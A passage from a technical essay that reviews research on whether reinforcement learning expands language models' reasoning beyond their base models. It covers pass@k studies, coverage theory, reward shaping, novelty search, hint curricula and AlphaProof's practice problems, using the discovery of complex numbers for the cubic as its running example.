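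Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The shortfall in success relative to the reference matches Cov_N up to constant factors. They don't prove this for reinforcement learning, but they note that researchers think methods like GRPO also need some form of coverage.

Pretraining instead minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log π̂(y|x), which can be low even when the model does very badly on a few questions. For example, on 100 questions with one correct answer each, model A might give every correct answer a probability of 1/20, while model B gives 90 of them a probability of 1 and the other ten a probability of one in a million. Using natural logarithms, the average loss is about 3.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so B is better by this measure. But with 100 attempts per question,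 A has a chance above 99% of solving any given question, while B almost certainly fails on ten of them. Cov_100 is 0 for A and 10% for B.

Answer length also distorts the loss. Chen and colleagues trained models to reason about graphs (networks of points and links) and made the answers longer. The excess loss over a whole answer grew in proportion to its length, but coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length. In some runs, the loss kept improving while coverage got worse. Coverage predicted success better than the loss did when N was large, and about as well when N was small.

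### A concept missing from the training text

The theory assumes that the pretraining data already contain high-reward answers with some minimum probability. Chen and colleagues see little hope for next-token prediction otherwise. Pretraining only on text from before 1545, when the solution to the cubic equation was published, would violate this assumption for that problem.

A model can have a very good coverage profile and still have such a gap. Suppose that a symbol appears in the source text with a tiny probability q, and that the training sample happens not to contain it. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the symbol a probability of zero. Its Cov_N is then only q for every N, but it will never produce the symbol, no matter how many attempts it makes. A model can lack an idea that a problem needs in the same way.

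Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that the last step of a language model's network gives every token some positive probability, so every finite answer has a positive probability too. For a missing concept, it matters how small that probability is.

Random typing would almost never produce the 24 characters of the three formulas that solve x³ − 3x − 1 = 0. If training has made each correct character 50% likely, given the ones before it, a model produces all 24 about once in 17 million attempts. At 90% per character, it does so about once in 13. The two models differ in how much of the surrounding algebra they have learned, and neither needs to have seen a complex number. Old text might also make the right step less likely than chance, because mathematicians who reached the square root of a negative number usually stopped there. Historical-cutoff models, which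 train only on text written before a chosen date, offer a way to measure this.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO on school and competition problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up with the trained models and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

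Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. The programming result matters because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model's pass@1 on held-out problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so training hadn't come close to making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

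The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems to check whether the models had guessed. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. On AIME, the base model had a valid line of reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. So guessing doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

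Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained model, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, and found that these answers were of the kind the base model was most likely to produce itself. The test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model.

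Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every k. This fits the view that models gain new ideas from text.

Wu and colleagues tracked individual questions instead of averages. They allowed far more attempts, from 1,024 to 8,192 per question for most models and 256 for OLMo, and counted a question as solved if at least one attempt passed the verifier.

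| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
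| OLMo-2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

For every model, the questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve. Reliability still improved greatly. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each.

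The counts are somewhat noisy because a question with a very low success rate can enter or leave the solved set by chance. Guessing may also help with this many attempts. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems (93.3%) and ProRL version 1 solved 25 (83.3%). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers may check only the final answer and that even rare false acceptances matter with so many attempts.

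### How training loses solutions

Making correct answers more frequent shouldn't, by itself, cause a model to lose anything. Wu and colleagues work out the ideal case. If a base model succeeds on a question with probability c, the update that best trades reward against distance from the base model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The success rate becomes

c′ = e^β·c / (1 − c + e^β·c),

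where a larger β puts more weight on reward. With c = 0.001 and e^β = 1,000, the success rate rises to about 50%. For positive β, c′ is never smaller than c, so pass@k can't fall for any k. A correct answer with probability zero stays at zero.

The losses must therefore come from how actual training departs from this ideal. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace them to the fact that all questions share one network. Suppose training updates the model on answer y to question x. For a small learning rate η, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another question x′ changes by approximately

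η × K × A,

where A is the advantage of y and K measures how similar the two answers' score functions are. If K is negative, rewarding y makes y′ less likely. If K is positive, punishing a failed y also makes y′ less likely. Either way, a correct answer to one question can become rarer because of training on another.

Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 updates. Pass@k fell more when training did more harm to correct answers outside the training batch. The models often kept earning rewards on problems that the base model already solved, but mostly failed on problems with rare solutions. A solution that never appears in a sampled group has no advantage to reinforce it, so nothing counteracts the side effects of other updates on it.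 Training mainly on problems with low success rates and adding a penalty for forgetting earlier behaviour improved pass@k.

This mechanism limits what we can conclude from the crossing curves. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%. The curves cross, but that is no evidence about whether training could have taught the model to solve a third question that the base model never solved. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a crossover reflects how training redistributes probability among questions and doesn't establish a ceiling.

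### Longer training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), is the standard counterexample. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for an unusually long time, using a version of GRPO modified to keep the policy from settling on a few answers too early. One modification limited how far the policy could move from a reference model and periodically replaced that reference with a more recent version of the policy. Liu and colleagues concluded that long training extends what a model can solve, particularly on tasks where the base model is weak.

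The table above includes two ProRL models, and both lost more questions than they gained. Four people worked on both ProRL and *The Invisible Leash*, so the disagreement is not simply between rival groups. Wu and colleagues do find tasks on which ProRL keeps its lead. On boxnet, a planning task, ProRL solved 49% with 16,384 attempts and its starting model solved 35%. The gap was wider than at 1,024 attempts, so the starting model showed no sign of catching up on this task.

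Part of ProRL's advantage on such tasks may come from better formatting. ProRL had trained on data from the same collection of puzzles, and its starting model often gave answers in a form that the verifier rejected. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the instructions and made the verifier more lenient before comparing the two models. They suggest that the remaining gains could come from better formatting or from combining steps that the starting model could do separately but rarely got right together.

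### The Manufactoria experiments

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the text version the paper describes, a program has only two kinds of machine. A puller reads and removes a colour at the front of the tape, and a painter adds one at the end. The team invented both the notation and the puzzles, so no model could have seen them in pretraining.

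The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept any tape containing a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. It used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test case earned a reward. The team then rewarded programs for the fraction of test cases they passed. The model could learn from this reward, but it stopped improving after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The team continued training from that point with the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test puzzles.

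The result contradicts a strong version of the view, which holds that problems stay out of reach if the starting model fails them in many attempts. It also shows a limit of outcome reward, which produced no improvement until partial credit had changed the model. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give the all-or-nothing reward a success to reinforce about every 13 updates. After the warm-up, reinforcement learning made a rare success common, which fits the coverage view. The warm-up had brought the model to that point by using information about partly correct programs, which a single score of 0 or 1 leaves out.

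Training on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, depending on which puzzles were used. The model first trained on basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice at matching patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, while practice at treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers did not. On PREPEND, a harder family, the rate of complete success stayed at zero throughout training even with partial credit.

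How new the solutions were is debatable. Sun and colleagues say that the two machines require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. But they also compare the game to building finite-state automata, simple machines that computer scientists routinely use to find patterns in strings, so the model had probably read about the underlying idea in another notation. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to carry out a procedure in an unfamiliar language, which is less than inventing an object like √−1 would require.

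A second experiment in the same work is more relevant to this distinction. The model had to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. After training on six separate skills, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that special starting conditions produce a perfectly repeating path.

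### Combining known skills

Much of mathematics consists of applying known operations in a new order, so reinforcement learning might go well beyond the base model by teaching it to combine operations it already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that models learn new skills this way.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes they hadn't seen before. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

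*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer in mathematics. Models trained on pairs of separate skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem required both. Accuracy remained near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. The model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning improved it on chains of three to five when its earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when that training had covered only the separate steps, even though the model could do every step. The paper notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues and concludes that, at least in its own setting, the model needs some examples of combining steps before reinforcement learning.

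Practice on combined problems seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary training, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks transferred better to the separate skills than training on the separate skills did to combined tasks.

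Cardano's substitution, the quadratic equation in u³, and writing √−121 are all combinations of this kind. Calculating with √−121 is different because the solver has to set aside a rule it has learned, and none of these experiments required a model to do that.

### Replications from 2026

Newer studies have found both patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that fall would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

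*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The task was to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. But the gap shrank from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

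Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might find more if models could interact with an environment over several turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this suggestion. Across several models and three training algorithms, trained agents continued to outperform their base models as the number of attempts grew.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a partly pretrained model and tested it on primary-school word problems. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly. When it followed supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, it only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally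 had a higher pass@k afterwards, as the coverage view predicts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. A few such gains would appear by chance even without training. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all of the first 256 attempts and then a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256. To separate learning from luck, researchers would have to give the untrained model a second set of attempts.

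### What counts as new

Much of the dispute depends on what "new" means. If an answer is new only when the base model could never produce it in any number of attempts, reinforcement learning never finds anything new, because the base model gives every finite answer some positive probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. By this definition, their claim is true of every language model and doesn't help predict what training can do.

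If an ability is "new" when the base model doesn't show it within the number of attempts tested, whether it counts as new can depend on that number. On one graph-colouring task, the model trained with ProRL solved 88% of the questions in a single attempt and all of them within eight. Its starting model solved none in one attempt, 29% in 256 and 90% in 4,096. The gap is therefore 71 points if the starting model gets 256 attempts, but 10 if it gets 4,096. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failed attempts at a question are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of one in 2,700.

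A fairer comparison would also count the attempts used in training. In the Manufactoria experiment, the 450 updates before the sudden improvement used about 346,000 attempts, or about 470 per training puzzle, whereas the starting model had 128 attempts per test puzzle. A solution that took the base model a billion attempts to find would not be practically available to it, but one that took a few hundred would need fewer attempts than the training used.

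For a concept with a probability of 10^-9, the two sides predict nearly the same thing. A run of a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of producing even one success, so outcome reward alone will almost certainly teach the model nothing. Something else has to raise the probability first. In these experiments, people raised it by providing worked solutions from a stronger model, partial credit from test cases, or practice on a closely related family of puzzles.

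## The view that agents can make their own intermediate feedback

An agent might be able to create its own intermediate feedback by scoring its own progress, rewarding itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, or practising on easier problems that it invents.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broadest case for this view. David Silver worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They argue that imitating human text can't produce theorems that nobody has written down yet. They also distrust human ratings, because if an expert scores an agent's steps before seeing their results, the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which measure an action's effects in the environment. They accept that a useful step may bring no immediate benefit or even do harm in the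 short term.

Silver and Sutton's objection to human ratings fits the cubic very well, since a panel of sixteenth-century algebraists would probably have marked √−121 down. Their remedy is to build rewards from signals in the world, and they list dozens, including costs, error rates, exam results and energy consumption. This fits the cubic less well because algebra has very few such signals. The nearest thing to an experiment is a numerical check, which can show that x³ − 3x − 1 = 0 has three real roots but not how to write them with radicals. The agent therefore has to make its own feedback on unfinished work.

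### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The most direct approach is reward shaping, which adds a bonus for partial progress to the original reward. A poorly designed bonus can teach the agent the wrong behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on every lap.

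Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form of bonus in 1999. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

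When the bonuses are added up over an episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If every final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. Each policy's average return therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides in a circle earns no net bonus for it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus for steps between states changes the best policy in at least one environment.

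The theorem doesn't cover how long a learner will take to find the best policy. Suppose that γ = 1 and the potential of a page of algebra is minus the degree of its equation. Along Cardano's route the potential goes from −3 to −6, then to −2 and finally to 0, so the steps earn −3, +4 and +2, for a total of 3. Any other complete solution also earns 3, so shaping doesn't penalize Cardano's route relative to the others. But a learner that has never got past the first step has only received the −3.

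The ideal potential of a state is the reward the best policy would collect from there onward. A correct step would leave this potential unchanged, and a mistake would lower it. But anyone who could calculate it would already know how to solve the problem. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a common family of learning algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential Φ. So shaping gives the agent only what the designer already believes about the states.

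The potential Φ can assign a number to any page, including one with the undefined symbol √−121 written on it, but it is hard to decide which number. Ordinary arithmetic defines neither √−121 nor 4/0, and treating 4/0 as a number quickly leads to contradictions. A useful potential would have to rank √−121 above 4/0 before anyone had found a consistent way to use either.

An agent can also learn a potential from its own results, as AlphaZero does with its estimate of who is winning. To do this, it needs attempts with different outcomes. Self-play, in which a program plays against itself, provides them from the start, because every decisive game has a winner and a loser, however badly both sides play. A solver working alone on one hard equation can fail on every attempt, which leaves it no difference in outcomes to learn from.

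### Rewarding novelty

An agent can reward itself for reaching states it hasn't seen before, instead of estimating how promising a state is. A simple version adds a bonus of β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and β scales the bonus. Other versions train a network to predict something about each state and use the prediction error as the bonus, on the grounds that the network predicts badly where it has little experience.

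The classic test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring anything. DeepMind's 2015 program, which matched people on many Atari games, scored zero. In 2018 an agent that Burda and colleagues trained with a prediction-error bonus averaged about 8,000 points, while an average human player scores about 4,700. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, averaged over 43,000, and over 650,000 when the team also gave it information such as the room number and the keys held.

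Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and treats screens that then look identical as one place. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to the moment it was there, tries random actions, and saves any new place it finds. Without the archive, an agent may use up the novelty bonus near a promising place, wander off, and never find its way back.

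Before they helped develop Go-Explore, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued for a more radical position. They held that the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal often don't look like the goal, so a search that rewards resemblance to it will discard them. In 2011 they tested this on simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. The ordinary method bred from the robots that finished closest to the exit and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search bred from the robots that finished farthest from where earlier robots had finished, with no reward for approaching the exit, and solved it in 39 of 40.

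The cubic seems to support Lehman and Stanley strongly, since an equation of degree six doesn't resemble a solution to an equation of degree three, and √−121 doesn't resemble the number 4. But in another of their experiments, they removed part of the maze's outer wall so that robots could wander off across empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit. It failed because the robots could always reach somewhere new, and almost none of those places were useful.

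An agent that can write any string on its scratchpad never runs out of new states. Yang and colleagues describe the state of a language model as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, with each new token added to the end. No state can then occur twice in one attempt, and few long ones will ever recur across attempts. Nearly every visit count is 1, so a bonus based on these counts rewards √−121 and "x))7+" equally, and the agent can most reliably collect more by continuing to write. A bonus based on the agent's errors in predicting the results of its actions fails in the opposite way. Writing a token always puts that token on the page, so the agent soon predicts this perfectly and the bonus falls to zero everywhere.

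Measuring novelty only on the Real board of the Two-Board Problem wouldn't be enough, because x + 1, x + 2 and x + 3 are all new legal expressions. The agent needs to treat these as the same place and √−121 as a different one. Go-Explore could do this by blurring the screen, because screens that look alike when blurred usually show similar situations in the game. In algebra, blurring would remove the minus sign, which is the only difference between √121 and √−121.

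### Hints from a known solution

Once Go-Explore has found a high-scoring run, it trains a policy to repeat that run, starting near the end and gradually moving the starting point earlier. Language models can learn in a similar way if they are given the opening of a worked solution and must finish it. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If a hint supplies the first 16 steps, the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, and a group of 16 attempts has about a 64% chance of containing a success. Training can then start, and the hint can shrink as the model improves.

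Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, used this method for mathematics in ten languages, where a model that reasons fairly well in English may fail every attempt in Thai or Arabic. They first gave the model a fixed portion of a stronger model's solution throughout training. The model learned to finish these partial solutions, so it earned more reward in training than it did with ordinary GRPO but did worse on the test, where it had no hints. Its answers also became longer and more repetitive.

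Fan and colleagues then withdrew the hints gradually. At step t of T, the model sees a fraction

½(1 + cos(πt/T))

of the solution, which is all of it at the start, half of it midway and about 15% at three-quarters of the way. The hints stop early for languages in which most groups of attempts already contain a success. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers in the right language was 28.6%, averaged over the ten languages. Ordinary GRPO reached only 3.3%, but this comparison is misleading because the test rejects any answer whose reasoning is in another language. GRPO with an added reward for keeping to the right language reached 26.3%, so the hints themselves gained perhaps two points. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 16.8% to 17.7%.

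Hints work just as well when an intermediate step is undefined. A prefix containing √−121 and the next two lines of algebra would get an agent past the step where it gets stuck. But someone has to write that prefix. Fan and colleagues took theirs from a teacher model that could already solve the problems, and no such teacher existed for the cubic before the sixteenth century.

### AlphaProof's practice problems

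AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, is the best evidence that an agent can manage with less help. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that mechanically checks every step of a proof. Silver and Sutton use AlphaProof as their main example from mathematics, although Silver advised the project.

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe AlphaProof as an agent whose state is whatever remains to be proved. Its actions are tactics, lines of Lean code that might rewrite an expression or split a goal into two. Lean either carries out a tactic or rejects it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is usually a single success signal for a completed proof. AlphaProof instead receives −1 for every step, so shorter proofs score higher,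 but the −1 is the same whether or not the step brings the proof closer to completion.

A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The program learns this estimate from its earlier proofs and uses it as a potential. A tree search uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. When a tactic splits the goal, the search first explores the part that looks hardest.

Before reinforcement learning, the network is pretrained on code and mathematical text and then learns to imitate human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Silver and Sutton write that there were about 100,000 human proofs and that the program generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning.

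AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations must have been wrong, but Chen and Jiang explain that this does little harm. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof of it without reference to the original. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it can also succeed when a statement is false. As in self-play, practice produces some successes even when nobody knows the answers in advance. The program favours problems that it has not yet solved or solves only sometimes, and it searches more on those it repeatedly fails to solve.

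For the hardest problems, this general training wasn't enough. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, added a second stage called test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof trains on the single problem it has to solve:

1. A language model writes a large set of variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations, analogous problems and versions with slightly altered assumptions. Hubert and colleagues put the number in the millions.
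2. A copy of the trained network tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target itself.
3. Lean checks each proof, and the network trains on the ones that pass.
4. The improved network returns to the problems it hasn't solved, and the cycle continues until it proves the target or the time runs out.

The variants can be quite mundane, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave these examples in an interview, which Rute (2024) relayed on the Lean community's chat forum.

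A series of task variants, each needing one more idea than the last, can save as many attempts as a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. This requires that there are no large gaps between variants and that practice on each one helps with the next.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and that the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof and a separate program for geometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They solved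 neither of the two combinatorics problems.

Chen and Jiang report that practice on variants often produces proofs that the general network hadn't found after days of search, so more searching alone doesn't explain the results. Another theorem prover, Kimina-Prover, has since used test-time reinforcement learning.

The hardest problem even required something that the question didn't mention. It concerned functions that turn rational numbers into rational numbers and satisfy a certain condition, and the solver had to find one for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two different values. One that works is

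f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. The sum is then 0 if r is a whole number and 2 if it isn't. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to grade the solutions, was impressed that the program could find a non-obvious construction of this kind.

Such a function is an intermediate object, and the program found it with outcome reward alone. But rounding, doubling and subtraction are already defined in Lean, so the program only had to combine known operations and never had to accept an undefined one. Chen and Jiang call Olympiad mathematics a "closed world" because everything a contestant needs is already in Mathlib or something like it, whereas research may require new definitions. Mathlib also has complex numbers, so AlphaProof's results can't show whether a program could invent them.

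### When the first success never comes

AlphaProof can build on a very large number of earlier proofs. Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could create useful practice for itself, using mathematics problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote practice problems, and another copy, the student, trained on them. The teacher earned a reward when the student improved on a small set of the hard problems.

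The student began to solve some of them. Sundaram and colleagues found that whether a practice problem made sense mattered more than whether the teacher's answer to it was right. Rewarding the teacher for the student's measured progress also worked better than rewarding it for an internal sign that the problems were interesting, which supports Silver and Sutton's preference for grounded rewards. The experiment suggests that a model can write useful practice problems for a task it can't yet do.

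It doesn't show that practice can start from a success rate of zero. A model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. The teacher's reward is also sparse. If none of the practice problems it writes helps the student solve a hard one, the teacher gets no reward and, like the student, has no signal to learn from.

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model learn more from its failures. The model makes an attempt, receives feedback in words as well as a score, and writes a reflection on what went wrong. It then tries again with the reflection in view. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt. If the second attempt succeeds, the model also trains to reproduce that attempt from the original task alone, so that it won't need the reflection later.

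One test of reflection used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models weren't told the rules and were rewarded only for finishing. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.87 with reflection, compared with 0.06 after ordinary training that used roughly the same amount of computation. A different model, with 7 billion parameters, improved only from 0.04 to 0.20. Reflection can therefore help a lot, but how much depends on the model. The model also gets no reward for a good diagnosis until some second attempt earns a reward.

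With the cubic, an agent may also draw the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. An agent that tries to take the square root of −121 on the Real board learns that the expression is illegal. The natural reflection is to avoid square roots of negative numbers, which is good advice on nearly every problem the agent has met so far.

### Easier versions of the cubic

Quadratic equations are the obvious preparation for cubics, but they don't require complex numbers. If the quadratic formula puts a negative number under the square root, the equation has no real solutions, and an agent can say so and get full reward. After enough practice it will do so every time. But in Cardano's formula for cubics, a negative number under the square root means that there are three real solutions. Practicing on quadratics therefore teaches the agent a rule that fails on the cubics for which it needs complex numbers.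 Since the same network answers all questions, rewarding the agent for stopping on quadratics may also make it more likely to stop on cubics.

Variants like Kohli's don't bring the agent any closer. For x³ − 3x − 1 = 0, the agent could prove that there are no solutions among the even numbers or the rationals, or that there is a solution between 1 and 2. These statements are all true, easy to prove and related to the target, but none involves the square root of a negative number.

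Cubics with only one real solution are much better practice. For Cardano's x³ + 6x = 20, the solution is

s² = 108, u³ = 10 + s, x = u − 2/u.

For the target it is

s² = −3/4, u³ = 1/2 + s, x = u + 1/u.

The two kinds of equation have the same form. Outcome reward can teach an agent to solve the first kind by splitting x into two parts and recognizing the quadratic in u³. To solve the target, the agent then only has to continue when the number under the square root is negative.

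The difficulty of this last step depends on the rules of the test. If the agent may introduce a symbol by stating its square, as in the repaired Two-Board Problem, it is allowed to carry on and might do so by chance. Training can reinforce carrying on if the agent still does it once in 1,000 attempts after practising on quadratics, but not if the rate has fallen to once in a billion. Leaving unsolvable quadratics out of the curriculum would help, but whoever left them out would need to suspect that stopping was a mistake. If the agent may use only real square roots, it can practise on cubics like Cardano's forever without meeting the missing step, because √108 is a real number.

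Someone who already has complex numbers can write ideal practice problems. Choose whole numbers a and b, with b not zero, and set

p = 3(a² + b²) and q = 2(a³ − 3ab²).

The equation x³ = px + q then has the solution 2a, and the cube roots in Cardano's formula can be taken as a + bi and a − bi. With a = 2 and b = 1, this gives x³ = 15x + 4. With a = b = 1, it gives x³ = 6x − 4, which has the solution 2. An agent could use these equations to test its arithmetic with imaginary numbers, since it can check the answers. But the recipe comes from multiplying out (a + bi)³, so whoever writes it must already know about imaginary numbers. The agent could also earn full reward on each equation by guessing, as it could on x³ = 15x + 4.

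The most helpful variant would be a generalisation that poses the same equation in a larger number system containing a square root of −1. AlphaProof's variants include generalisations, so a language model could in principle propose this one. How often it would do so depends on its coverage, as before, but the unlikely step is now writing the right problem instead of the right solution. Once someone has defined the larger system, Lean can check a proof of the variant, but it can't score whether the system was worth defining.

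## The view that new concepts come from something other than reward

Some researchers think that a solver gets new concepts from sources other than reward, for instance from a pattern in its failures or from naming a step that keeps recurring. In their view, reward makes the solver better at choosing among the moves it already has but doesn't give it new ones.

### Concepts that reorder moves and concepts that add them

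The mathematician Asvin G. argues for this view in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2026) by distinguishing two kinds of concept. An implicit concept changes which of a fixed set of moves the solver tries first. For example, a chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous guides the player's calculation without adding a legal move to the game. An explicit concept adds a move that the solver couldn't make before. Asvin G. describes reinforcement learning as a way of acquiring implicit concepts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by learning better priorities among the legal moves, and Go required no explicit concepts.

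He argues that mathematics often does require more, and his example is the mutilated chessboard. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Every attempt fails, and each failure rules out only that one arrangement.

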